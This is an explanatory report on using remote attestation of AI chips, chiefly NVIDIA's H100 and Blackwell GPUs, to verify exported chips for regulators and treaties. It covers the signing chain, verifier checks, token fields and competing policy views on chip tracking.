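# Remote attestation of AI chips to regulators and other third parties

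## What remote attestation is and who takes part

Remote attestation is a way for a computing device to prove facts about itself to someone elsewhere. The device records what it is and which software it started with, then signs that record with a secret key held in its hardware. It sends the signed record to a recipient, who checks the signature and compares the record with what an acceptable device should report. Companies use the technique mainly to check a rented machine before they trust it with confidential data. Legislators and researchers are now asking whether it could also serve people who never use the machine, such as a regulator enforcing export controls or a state checking on a treaty partner.

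Suppose an exporter sells 1,000 AI chips to a data center abroad. A year later, a regulator wants to know whether the data center still has those chips and whether they run approved firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. The regulator could send an inspector to count servers and read serial numbers, but inspectors can be deceived. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Department of Justice, March 2026) describes an indictment alleging that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers, many of which went on to China. The conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to fool the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, according to the indictment, two of them used a hair dryer to move labels and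 serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reported that one of the three defendants has pleaded guilty.

Remote attestation relies on a secret key inside the chip that, unlike a serial number, nobody should be able to copy. It would fill a gap in export controls, which assume that authorities can verify who uses a chip after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls provide no means of doing so. Congress has taken up the problem in the Chip Security Act. One version of its text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. (In that text, "attestations" are periodic statements by a company, not signed reports from a chip.)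 In November 2026 the act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Hashes, signatures and measured boot

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. For the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A verifier can therefore identify a large firmware image by its 32-byte hash.

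A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed an exact message. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The signature does not identify the signer, so the reader also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or company. Checking the certificate's own signature may require another certificate, and so on up to a root key that the reader already trusts. In an AI chip, this chain typically runs from the key that signs reports, through a device identity key unique to that chip and fixed in it at manufacture, to the manufacturer's root key. Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that without the chain, a verifier knows only that some key signed the hash.

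Measured boot supplies the content that the chip signs. A computer starts in stages: a small program in read-only memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the core of the operating system, the kernel. Under measured boot each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. The recorded hash is called a measurement, and the device folds it into a protected register that software can extend but cannot overwrite:

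new register value = hash(old register value, new measurement)

Each register value depends on every measurement before it. A malicious bootloader cannot erase its own entry, because the firmware recorded the bootloader's hash before running it, and no later entry will return the register to the value a clean start would have produced. Nothing measures the first stage, so everyone has to assume it behaves correctly. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

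Secure boot uses some of the same machinery for a different purpose. Each stage checks the signature on the next and refuses to run code without a valid one, but outsiders don't learn the result. Attestation tells an outsider which code ran, though it doesn't block any code itself. For example, if researchers find a serious flaw in an old firmware version, secure boot will still accept it because the manufacturer's signature remains valid, unless the chip also blocks old releases. An attestation report shows the old version, so the verifier can reject it. Designers usually want both. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI facilities, calls for accelerators (chips specialized for AI calculations) to sign the measurements they collect during secure boot with hardware-protected keys, so that a remote party can check them without trusting the host computer.

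Remote attestation reached ordinary PCs with the Trusted Platform Module, a small security component whose specification is now an international standard. Processor makers later built attestation into the main chip. It first covered single protected applications, as in Intel's SGX, and then whole virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud companies rent out. Accelerators gained attestation last, and Nvidia's H100 has its own identity key and measurements.

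### The roles, and one exchange from request to decision

The usual names for the participants come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an informational Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It is not a formal internet standard, and it defines roles and messages but leaves the protocols to others.

| Role | Task | In the export example |
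|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, the signed claims about its own identity and state | Each of the 1,000 chips |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's key and for its ability to measure and sign correctly | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that acceptable firmware should produce | Usually the manufacturer again |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against endorsements, reference values and a policy, then issues a result | A service run by the manufacturer, the regulator or a contractor |
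| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator |

One organization can hold several of these roles. NVIDIA runs services for verification, reference values and certificate status, so a regulator that used all three would depend on one company for nearly every step.

An exchange could run as follows, in the pattern that Birkholz and colleagues call a background check.

1. The regulator obtains a nonce from the verifier. This is a random number for this request only, so that an old answer will not fit. The regulator sends it to the data center, which passes it to the chip.
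2. The chip collects its measurements, adds the nonce and signs the bundle. This is the evidence.
3. The data center returns the evidence to the regulator, who forwards it to the verifier without having to interpret it.
4. The verifier follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root, makes sure that nobody has revoked any of them, and checks both the signature and the nonce.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values and applies its policy, for instance that the firmware must not be older than a given version. It then signs a result, which may be a plain pass or fail or a fuller description.
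6. The regulator applies a policy of its own and decides whether to accept the answer, ask for an explanation or send an inspector.

The regulator's own policy in the last step matters because a manufacturer's endorsement shows only that a chip is genuine, not which chip it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, a thousand valid answers to the regulator could come from a thousand other chips, or from one chip answering a thousand times. To rule this out, someone must record the public keys of the exported chips at the time of sale, and the regulator must check the answers against that list. Even then, a correct answer does not show that the chip is still in the licensed building, since the data center could forward the request to a chip elsewhere.

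Birkholz and colleagues also describe a "passport" pattern, in which the data center itself would submit the evidence to the verifier, receive a signed result, and show that result to whoever asks, as a traveler shows a passport at several borders. The regulator would never see the raw evidence, which an owner worried about confidentiality may prefer, and several regulators could accept the same result. But the regulators would have to decide how old a result can be.

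The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) stresses that a verifier must be able to grant or withhold privileges based on the result, because results that go into a log nobody reads do not improve security. A cloud customer can withhold its data if the check fails. A regulator who receives a bad result, or none, has nothing comparable to withhold immediately, so the consequence has to come from a license condition, an inspection right or a penalty set out in advance.

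### When the owner of the chip is the adversary

The leading commercial use of attestation on AI chips is confidential computing, in which work runs in a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's operator cannot read. The customer rents a machine in someone else's building and worries that the operator, or a rogue employee, will look at the data. Gloria Z describes the adversary in this setting as a dishonest operator or service provider who wants to cut corners commercially. The technology's designers concentrated on software attacks and relied on measures such as cameras and locked cages to address much of the physical risk.

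When attestation is used for oversight, the owner, operator and user of the chips may be a single company, or may collude, and the only party that wants a truthful report is outside the data center. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this as a different kind of threat model, in which the users themselves could be the attackers. They could gain large economic or military advantages from covert evasion, so protections against tampering may need to be unusually reliable. The locked cages don't help, because the owner has the keys. Anyone who obtains a chip's signing key can sign any measurements they like without the chip.

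A milder form of this problem arises with devices such as mobile phones. Birkholz and colleagues note that a phone's user must not be able to extract its attestation keys, since that would allow forged evidence. They also warn that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may choose to trust only devices in a secure place, such as its own premises. A regulator cannot do this in the export example, because every chip sits on the premises of the party under scrutiny.

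How capable an adversary to plan for is a matter of judgment. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for licensing circuits inside chips, takes as its main case a clandestine non-state project with about $1 billion and serious hardware expertise. Its harder case is a state that possesses the chips and may have helped design or manufacture them. The $1 billion figure does not look too high given the $2.5 billion of servers in the dummy-server indictment, though buying servers takes far less skill than extracting keys from them. Ansari argues that regulators should ask for tamper evidence of the kind that nuclear inspectors rely on, rather than unbreakable hardware. Under that standard, an owner may be able to interfere with a chip, but not without leaving traces. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that assumes a hostile owner.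 A separate processor signs claims about the AI chip, and a sealed enclosure triggers the erasure of the signing keys if anyone tampers with it.

Commercial demand will probably not close this gap by itself. Gloria Z is hopeful that the market for private AI services will pay for much of the auditing infrastructure that oversight needs, which seems plausible for things like published software and public logs. But Gloria Z also concedes that a company gains little from making its service robust against extreme adversaries, and those are the adversaries that would matter most for a treaty.

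### Identity, configuration and activity

A regulator also has to decide which kind of fact it wants the chip to prove. An identity claim specifies which chip is responding. A configuration claim describes the chip's state, including its firmware version, security settings, and whether its confidential-computing mode is on. An activity claim describes what the chip has computed, such as how many operations it performed or which model it trained. Answering the question about the 1,000 exported chips requires only identity and configuration claims. Enforcing a limit on large training runs requires activity claims, which ordinary attestation supports much less well.

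One reason is that measurements describe software at the moment it starts. Gloria Z points out that a program can be present without ever running, and that someone who later takes control of the kernel could replace files without changing the launch measurement. Another reason is that a report may cover one virtual machine while the operator starts a second, unmonitored one on the same hardware. In Gloria Z's rough calculation of how much this could hide, the owner of a data center with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, conceals 1% of the total, or 10^17 operations per second. After 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, this adds up to 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

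Several proposals would extend attestation to chips' activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests workload certificates, in which chips sign a statement that a given model came from specific code and data, or that a given text came from a specific model and input. Developers have already released a limited open-source version. These certificates cover the work an owner declares but don't show whether the owner has another, undeclared cluster. Counting operations on the chip would be more direct, but Ansari rates that as still needing research and development. The H100 has performance counters, but its designers built them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware.

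*Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which shows a regulator what happened, from verification, which shows that the monitoring report is true. Attestation is a form of verification. The chip already stores its identity and configuration, so it only has to sign them. For activity, someone must first build a meter or log that captures all of the chip's work, because a log can carry a valid signature and still be incomplete.

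## How a current data-center GPU proves its identity and firmware

Suppose the 1,000 exported chips are H100s, data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Each can already sign a statement about its identity and firmware, because NVIDIA built attestation into the H100 for confidential computing. A regulator could use the same hardware and much of the same software for its request.

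NVIDIA has published the software that requests a report and definitions of the report's fields, but it has disclosed much less about what happens inside the chip. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University have worked out some of this. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) added recording code to the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver, the program through which a computer controls its GPU. They ran it on a server with eight H100s and compared the recorded traffic with NVIDIA's patents and a company presentation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) revised the account. Both papers describe the H100 with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, and NVIDIA has since released newer ones.

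### From the factory to a running GPU

NVIDIA burns the device identity key into fuses on the GPU, which nobody can rewrite afterwards, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The GPU also contains several small processors that do no AI work themselves. Three of them matter for attestation:

- The FSP (Foundation Security Processor) starts first, from code in read-only memory, and checks the firmware that comes next.
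- The GSP (GPU System Processor) manages the GPU and answers the driver's requests, including requests for measurements.
- SEC2 (Secure Processor) checks and decrypts incoming data and commands. According to NVIDIA's patents, it is also the only processor that can read the device identity key.

When the GPU powers on, they start in a fixed order.

1. Some boards carry a separate security chip, the external root of trust. It controls the flash memory that holds the GPU's basic firmware, and it checks the FSP's firmware before anything else happens.
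2. The FSP's own read-only code checks that firmware a second time, and the FSP starts.
3. The driver tells the FSP where to find the next program and supplies the program's hash and signature. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts the program on the GSP.
4. That program checks the GSP's main firmware and loads it.
5. The GSP starts SEC2.

The overall order of the steps comes from a reply in a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* Gu and colleagues attribute the reply to an NVIDIA engineer. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the third and fourth steps in more detail.

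A GPU's firmware comes from two places. The basic firmware, called the VBIOS, is stored in flash memory on the board. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which loads it onto the GPU at startup, so NVIDIA can update it by releasing a new driver. An honest data center's measurements will change whenever it installs one. The GPU does not measure the driver itself, which runs on the host computer's main processor. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that verification still passed with a modified driver component loaded. A matching "driver" measurement therefore covers only the firmware that the driver delivered to the GPU.

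### The attestation key and the signed report

The device identity key does not sign reports directly. According to the 2026 paper by Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines a secret from its fuses with measurements of particular firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key:

attestation key = derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The identity key then signs a certificate for the public half of the attestation key, and the private half signs the reports. A GPU that starts different firmware gets a different attestation key. The certificate also contains a firmware identifier, which the verifier compares with the report. Gu and colleagues' 2025 paper instead described the input as measurements of certain security fuses, but the firmware identifier in the certificate fits the newer account better.

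A regulator would need to keep a list of exported chips, and that list should contain the public halves of the device identity keys, which stay the same for the life of the chip. If the 2026 account is right, an attestation key can change when the owner updates the firmware, so a list of attestation keys would go out of date.

Requests for reports use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol that lets a computer ask a component to authenticate itself and disclose its measurements. The main commands NVIDIA lists for its network devices fetch a certificate, challenge the device to prove that it holds its key, and fetch measurements.

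1. The verifier, or software acting for it, generates a nonce.
2. A program on the host computer hands the nonce to the driver, which sends the GSP an SPDM request for signed measurements.
3. The GPU returns an attestation report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block of data identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.
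4. The program collects the certificates that the verifier will need. Two of them come from the GPU and three from the driver.

The host computer, which belongs to the data center in the export example, relays every message. It can withhold a report but cannot alter one without invalidating the signature.

In confidential computing, the driver and the GPU also use SPDM to agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt traffic between them. Gu and colleagues counted 44 such keys on an H100. A regulator who only wants to know which chip is present and what firmware it runs can ignore these keys.

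### What the verifier checks

The five certificates form a chain from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root:

attestation certificate → device identity certificate → provisioner certificate → model certificate → root certificate

The verifier replaces the root certificate that the driver supplied with its own copy, because a dishonest driver could otherwise deliver an entirely forged chain of certificates, including the root. The verifier then checks the signatures along the chain and uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

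Next, the verifier checks the report's signature and nonce. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions and fetches a file of reference values for each from NVIDIA, which calls these values "golden measurements." It also checks each file's signature and certificate chain. The GPU fails if any measurement in the report differs from the permitted values.

A GPU can fail this check even if no one has tampered with it. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that on certain Hopper GPUs, a repair that permanently switches off a faulty memory channel also changes the measurements, which can cause a mismatch.

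If every check passes, the customer of a confidential-computing service can let the GPU start work. According to NVIDIA, the user or the data center's management software must explicitly set the GPU to a "ready" state, but only when confidential computing is on. In the export example, the data center controls that setting, so a failed check would not stop the chip from working.

### One result, field by field

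The verifier issues its result as a token, a short piece of signed text in the standard Entity Attestation Token format. NVIDIA splits the result into an overall token and a separate token for each device. The overall token records whether the whole request passed and contains a hash of each device's claims, so nobody can replace one GPU's results with another's without detection.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines the fields, 31 of them per device in version 3.0. In its guide to GPU attestation, Intel (2026) published a sample result for Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. The most useful fields for a regulator are these:

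| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_nonce` | 32 bytes, beginning dfd20f0d | The nonce for this request |
| `hwmodel` | GB100 | The hardware model |
| `ueid` | a 48-digit number | The device's unique identifier |
| `secboot` | true | Secure boot is on |
| `dbgstat` | disabled | The GPU's debugging facilities are off |
| `measres` | success | The measurements match the reference values |
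| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | 590.48.01 | The driver version |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | 97.00.D9.00.35 | The VBIOS version |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | true | The GPU's report contains the nonce it received |
| `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status` | good | No one has revoked the certificates |

The regulator would first check that the nonce equals the one it sent. It would then compare the device identifier, which shows which GPU produced the report, with the list of exported chips. To interpret the hardware model, the regulator needs a table that matches NVIDIA's names for the silicon, such as "GB100", to product names such as B200, which buyers and export licenses would more likely use.

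`secboot` and `dbgstat` indicate how far the rest of the report can be trusted. If secure boot was off, the GPU might have started firmware that NVIDIA never signed. Debugging lets engineers inspect or change a chip's internal state, so a report from a GPU with debugging on is much less trustworthy.

`measres` reports the result of comparing the measurements in one word. An older version of the cloud service's result also listed which measurements had failed to match, but version 3.0 does not define a field for this. A regulator who sees "fail" would need the underlying report to find out whether the cause was an outdated driver, a repaired memory channel or something worse. Other fields narrow the possibilities a little by recording, for example, whether the verifier could fetch each file of reference values and whether the file's version matched the GPU's. A network fault that keeps the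 verifier from fetching a file would thus look different from a GPU with the wrong firmware.

In Intel's sample, the certificates behind the reference values expire in late 2027, but the certificate chain behind the GPU's report expires on December 31, 9999, which in effect means never. If somebody extracts a GPU's key, NVIDIA therefore has to revoke the certificate rather than wait for it to expire. NVIDIA can also suspend a certificate temporarily, and the token has a separate warning field for that case.

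NVIDIA's guide describes one check as confirming that the GPU belongs to the Ampere or Hopper generation, but the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample also pass it. The description looks outdated, and a regulator who wrote rules from the guide alone would reject valid results.

Several facts that a regulator might want have no field, including the chip's location, owner and workload. Version 3.0 also has no separate field for whether confidential-computing mode is on.

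Most of the token's fields record the verifier's conclusions, such as whether a signature was valid, and the token does not contain the GPU's original report. A regulator that receives only the token therefore has to trust whoever ran the verifier. To repeat the checks, the regulator would also have to ask the data center for the report and certificates.

### NVIDIA's cloud service and the local verifier

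NVIDIA offers two ways to run these checks. With the cloud-based NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, software at the data center collects the evidence and sends it to NVIDIA, which runs the checks and returns a signed token. According to NVIDIA, the service runs in a protected environment that supports attestation. The company collects IP addresses and the unique identities of the GPUs that use the service, so NVIDIA could see which chips a regulator relying on the service was checking, and when.

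The alternative is a local verifier, which makes the comparison on a computer of the user's choosing. It still uses NVIDIA's services for both reference values and revocation status, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. The newer attestation toolkit may reduce this dependence for reference values, since NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++* includes a store for them on the local file system. A local store would not help with revocation, because an old answer could miss a recently revoked certificate. A verifier on a network without internet access would need a trusted way to import up-to-date revocation status.

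Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can check an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU in one request, but it still depends on NVIDIA for the GPU check. By default, Intel checks only the evidence from its own processor and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, the customer gets an error instead of a token. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, which removes the need to send NVIDIA the evidence but still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

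*Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which makes sense for a customer without the staff to maintain a verifier. A regulator is concerned instead with who controls the computer that makes the comparison. In confidential computing, a local verifier can run inside the customer's protected virtual machine at the data center. In the export example, that virtual machine would belong to the party under scrutiny, so the regulator should run the verifier on its own premises. This looks practical because NVIDIA's toolkit has separate commands for collecting evidence and checking it. The data center could run the first and send the output to the regulator, who would run the second.

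### What outsiders do not know

Public sources disagree about which processor signs the report. NVIDIA's patents assign the job to SEC2, while a 2023 NVIDIA presentation suggests the FSP, as Gu and colleagues pointed out in 2025. The engineer in the 2024 forum thread said that an "Attestation partition" on the GSP signs it.

Gu and colleagues (2026) lean toward SEC2 and suggest that NVIDIA moved functions between processors as its designs developed. But they also link the device identity certificate to the GSP's read-only startup code, which fits the engineer's answer better. Outsiders can't settle the question without access to the design.

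Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because both lie inside the part of the system that users have to trust anyway. That seems right for a cloud customer who trusts the whole GPU, but it is less reassuring when the chip's owner is the adversary. To judge how hard it would be to extract the signing key, an evaluator has to know which processor can read the key and what other code runs there.

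Gu and colleagues also could not determine how SEC2 receives its firmware or how NVIDIA updates it. They expect the firmware to carry an NVIDIA signature that the GSP checks, but they call this speculation. The Linux kernel documentation describes a startup sequence for Hopper and Blackwell that does not involve SEC2, but Gu and colleagues concluded from reading NVIDIA's driver that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell. The two accounts may describe different options, since the kernel documentation covers a simplified sequence for one particular driver.

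No public document explains all the control registers that the H100 leaves readable when confidential computing is on. Control registers are small memory locations through which software reads or changes the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues read the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space, about 4.2 million locations, with confidential computing off and then on. With it on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, as expected from the firewall that hides registers from the host computer, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. Some registers must stay visible so that the host can manage the GPU, and the experiment did not show that any of them is dangerous. Gu and colleagues called on NVIDIA to publish the registers' functions and explain why they need to be accessible.

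### Support by generation and by manufacturer

When the 2025 paper by Gu and colleagues came out, NVIDIA had disabled confidential computing spanning multiple Hopper GPUs and had not yet released support for Blackwell. Both have since changed, and by June 2026 Intel had validated attestation for single and multiple GPUs on the H100 and the B200.

| Generation | Products | Attestation in late 2026 |
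|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 and others | SPDM only as a proof of concept |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Single GPUs; several GPUs together in a special mode |
| Blackwell | B200, RTX Pro 6000 and others | Single GPUs; several together on the B200 |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Part of the product's design, for a whole rack |

The entry for Ampere is based on a reply in a 2024 forum thread, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*. For a single GPU, NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the attestation process and the resulting claims as identical on Hopper and Blackwell, so a regulator could use the same software for both.

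A chip's generation does not guarantee that it supports confidential computing, however. The GB10, a small Blackwell chip for desktop machines, does not, according to the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. One preview edition of NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the larger B300 as supported for single and multiple GPUs. A rule that required attestation would therefore have to name specific products, and someone would have to keep the list up to date.

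Public information about Rubin comes mostly from announcements. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported in mid-2026 that the platform provides hardware-level attestation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin alongside Hopper and Blackwell, but in May 2026 Red Hat (2026) still described confidential computing on Rubin as a future capability. A month later, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), gave a talk on attesting the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack whose dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches have to act as one trusted system. They described this requirement and gaps in the standards for attestation policies as challenges. Before writing rules for Rubin, a regulator should ask to see a complete attestation report from a working rack.

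NVIDIA originally offered attestation only for confidential computing, which requires a compatible main processor and a protected virtual machine. Its current toolkit also supports "general" attestation of supported GPUs outside that mode, a change that matters more for oversight than the arrival of any one chip. Intel warns that checking the GPU alone does not give a customer a complete confidential-computing system, because the main processor handles the data before the GPU does. A hospital protecting patient records therefore has good reason to check both. A regulator that only wants to know whether a particular H100 still exists and runs approved firmware is not protecting data, so it may not need the data center to change how it runs its machines.

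This process is specific to NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's system as the first commercial version of confidential computing on GPUs, and they cite research designs for other kinds of accelerator. A data center might also contain AMD's Instinct accelerators, Google's TPUs or Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend, and a regulator could not check any of these against NVIDIA's root certificate or reference values. For each manufacturer, the regulator would need a root key that it trusts, a source of reference values and a way to learn of revoked certificates. SPDM and the Entity Attestation Token are open standards, so other manufacturers can adopt the same message formats, but Nertney and Gilson report that implementations across the industry are inconsistent.

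## Four views on relying on chip attestation for oversight

A regulator with a list of the right identifiers could request signed reports from the 1,000 exported H100s today. People who work on export controls and AI treaties disagree about how far it should rely on those reports. Some want to start with the keys and software already in the chips, while others would first build hardware that rival governments can examine. Chipmakers have mostly wanted to leave such checks to their customers. A few critics would put the effort into inspections, sales records and sensors outside the chip. Some people hold more than one of these views.

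### Use what the chips already have

Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed computer chips during his earlier career in physics, said in May 2025 that the technology to track exported chips was readily available and that Nvidia's products already contained much of it. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that independent technical experts agreed, although Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its chips after selling them. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations said the company was already tracking the AI chips in its own data centers for security. Ten days after Foster's statement, a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

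Most supporters have in mind a method that combines the GPU's identity key with a clock. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a request and times the signed reply. As Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, no signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip can't be much farther away than its buyer claims.

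IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the whole system could be ready in as little as six months. The system would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers near major data centers, at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. For comparison, a Financial Times investigation found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months. But the IAPS estimates cover equipment, and a regulator would also have to pay people to follow up on the results.

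Supporters think the check would be useful even if it could be beaten. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, has no idea which chips to investigate once they have gone overseas. He said that even a check that only located chips by country would separate chips that are very likely where they should be from those that deserve a closer look.

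Suppose, for illustration, that smugglers have taken 10 of the 1,000 exported chips, and those 10 never answer. About 50 of the other 990 are also silent, for innocent reasons such as repairs. An inspector who checked chips at random would find, on average, one smuggled chip in every 100, compared with one in every six if they checked only the silent chips. The advantage shrinks if smugglers can produce valid answers. Five out of six silent chips would still belong to honest owners, so the regulator couldn't treat silence as proof of guilt.

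The nonprofit Center for AI Safety supports this approach through its advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund's *The Chip Security Act* mainly responds to the charge that location checks amount to a backdoor or a kill switch. In the version it favors, software controlled by the chip's owner would answer location requests over the same authenticated channels that Nvidia's attestation services already use. The software could not read what the chip was processing or switch the chip off, and a chip that had moved would keep running. Location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A data center with no outside network connection could have an on-site audit instead.

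The Action Fund also makes a commercial argument. If officials can't tell where chips go, they have to choose between blocking sales to whole regions and tolerating smuggling. Verification would let them approve more exports to countries they trust. This argument may explain some of the support on the right. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) called timing-based verification one of the most promising solutions.

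Supporters differ on what should happen to a chip that fails a check. The Action Fund stresses that the Chip Security Act does not require a mechanism for disabling chips. Foster wants to go further, and told Reuters in 2025 that unlicensed chips should be unable to boot. He acknowledged that this would be technically more complex than checking their location. His proposal also needs a far more reliable check than Fist's does. A 5% false alarm rate is a nuisance if each alarm only adds a chip to an inspector's list, but it would shut down 50 of an honest operator's 1,000 chips if each alarm stopped a chip from starting.

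### Build hardware that rival states can inspect

An export regulator can tolerate missing some smuggled chips, but under a treaty on dangerous AI, a state that believed a false report might fall irreversibly behind a rival. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple start from this problem in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They expect major states to resist strict limits on their own AI development unless they have credible assurance that their competitors have accepted the same limits. Inspections could provide that assurance, but thorough ones would expose military and commercial secrets that might help the other side catch up.

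A neutral inspector could look at everything and report only whether each party had complied, but hardly any institution has the trust of all the major powers. Petrie and his co-authors therefore want to build the inspector into the hardware, as an extra processor between each AI chip and the outside world. Together, these processors could confirm, for example, that a developer had trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of operations, without disclosing the exact number.

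Most of the proposal's requirements follow from the need for both sides to trust the device. The design would be fully open source, so that each state's engineers could search it for hidden functions. The enclosure would have to withstand tampering by a state. The parties would also monitor the supply chain to check that the factory builds the published design. The mechanism that erases the keys after tampering would be separate from the extra processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, because a government would be unlikely to install hardware that let a rival disable its data centers.

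Gloria Z reached a similar conclusion about confidential computing in an essay for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay does not necessarily reflect the institute's views. Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem. Anyone who can certify new keys could in principle forge a report without extracting a key from a chip. A manufacturer could let an auditor into its factories, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers based in one country would probably be unacceptable for a treaty.

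Gloria Z is less interested in a new device than Petrie and his co-authors are, and would start with commercial products and push their makers to open them to inspection. Some open designs for security chips already exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, and products such as Chromebooks use some of this work. Rivals already depend on the same cryptographic methods and the same Linux kernel, in part because anyone can examine them. This precedent is encouraging, but it fits hardware less well than software, because an expert can rebuild a program from its published source code and compare the result with the distributed file, whereas comparing a finished chip with its published design is much harder. Gloria Z acknowledges that manufacturing and supply chains remain opaque.

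The main drawback of this approach is delay. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer, compared with the six months IAPS estimates for a firmware-based system. Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and want development to begin as soon as possible. They think export controls and demand for better protection of AI models could drive much of the early work.

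Petrie's statements show that a person can support both approaches. He told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the key needed for location checks is already in the company's processors. (Petrie works at the Future of Life Institute, a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Today's chips could be good enough to use against smugglers but still fall well short of what a treaty would need. The approaches conflict mainly if governments settle for a cheap early system and stop funding a better one, or postpone the cheap system until the better one is ready.

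### Keep attestation in the customer's hands

The first argument for leaving attestation to customers is that a foreign company may buy a different chip if it suspects that an American one reports on the company or contains a way to disable the chip. Nvidia has said that its GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches and that both are bad ideas. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

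Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, is built on that distinction. It is a free, open-source service for owners of large numbers of GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia told customers in May 2026 that the service would help them see all their GPUs worldwide, monitor the condition of the machines and verify the GPUs' integrity cryptographically. Owners therefore have reasons to install it that are unrelated to export controls.

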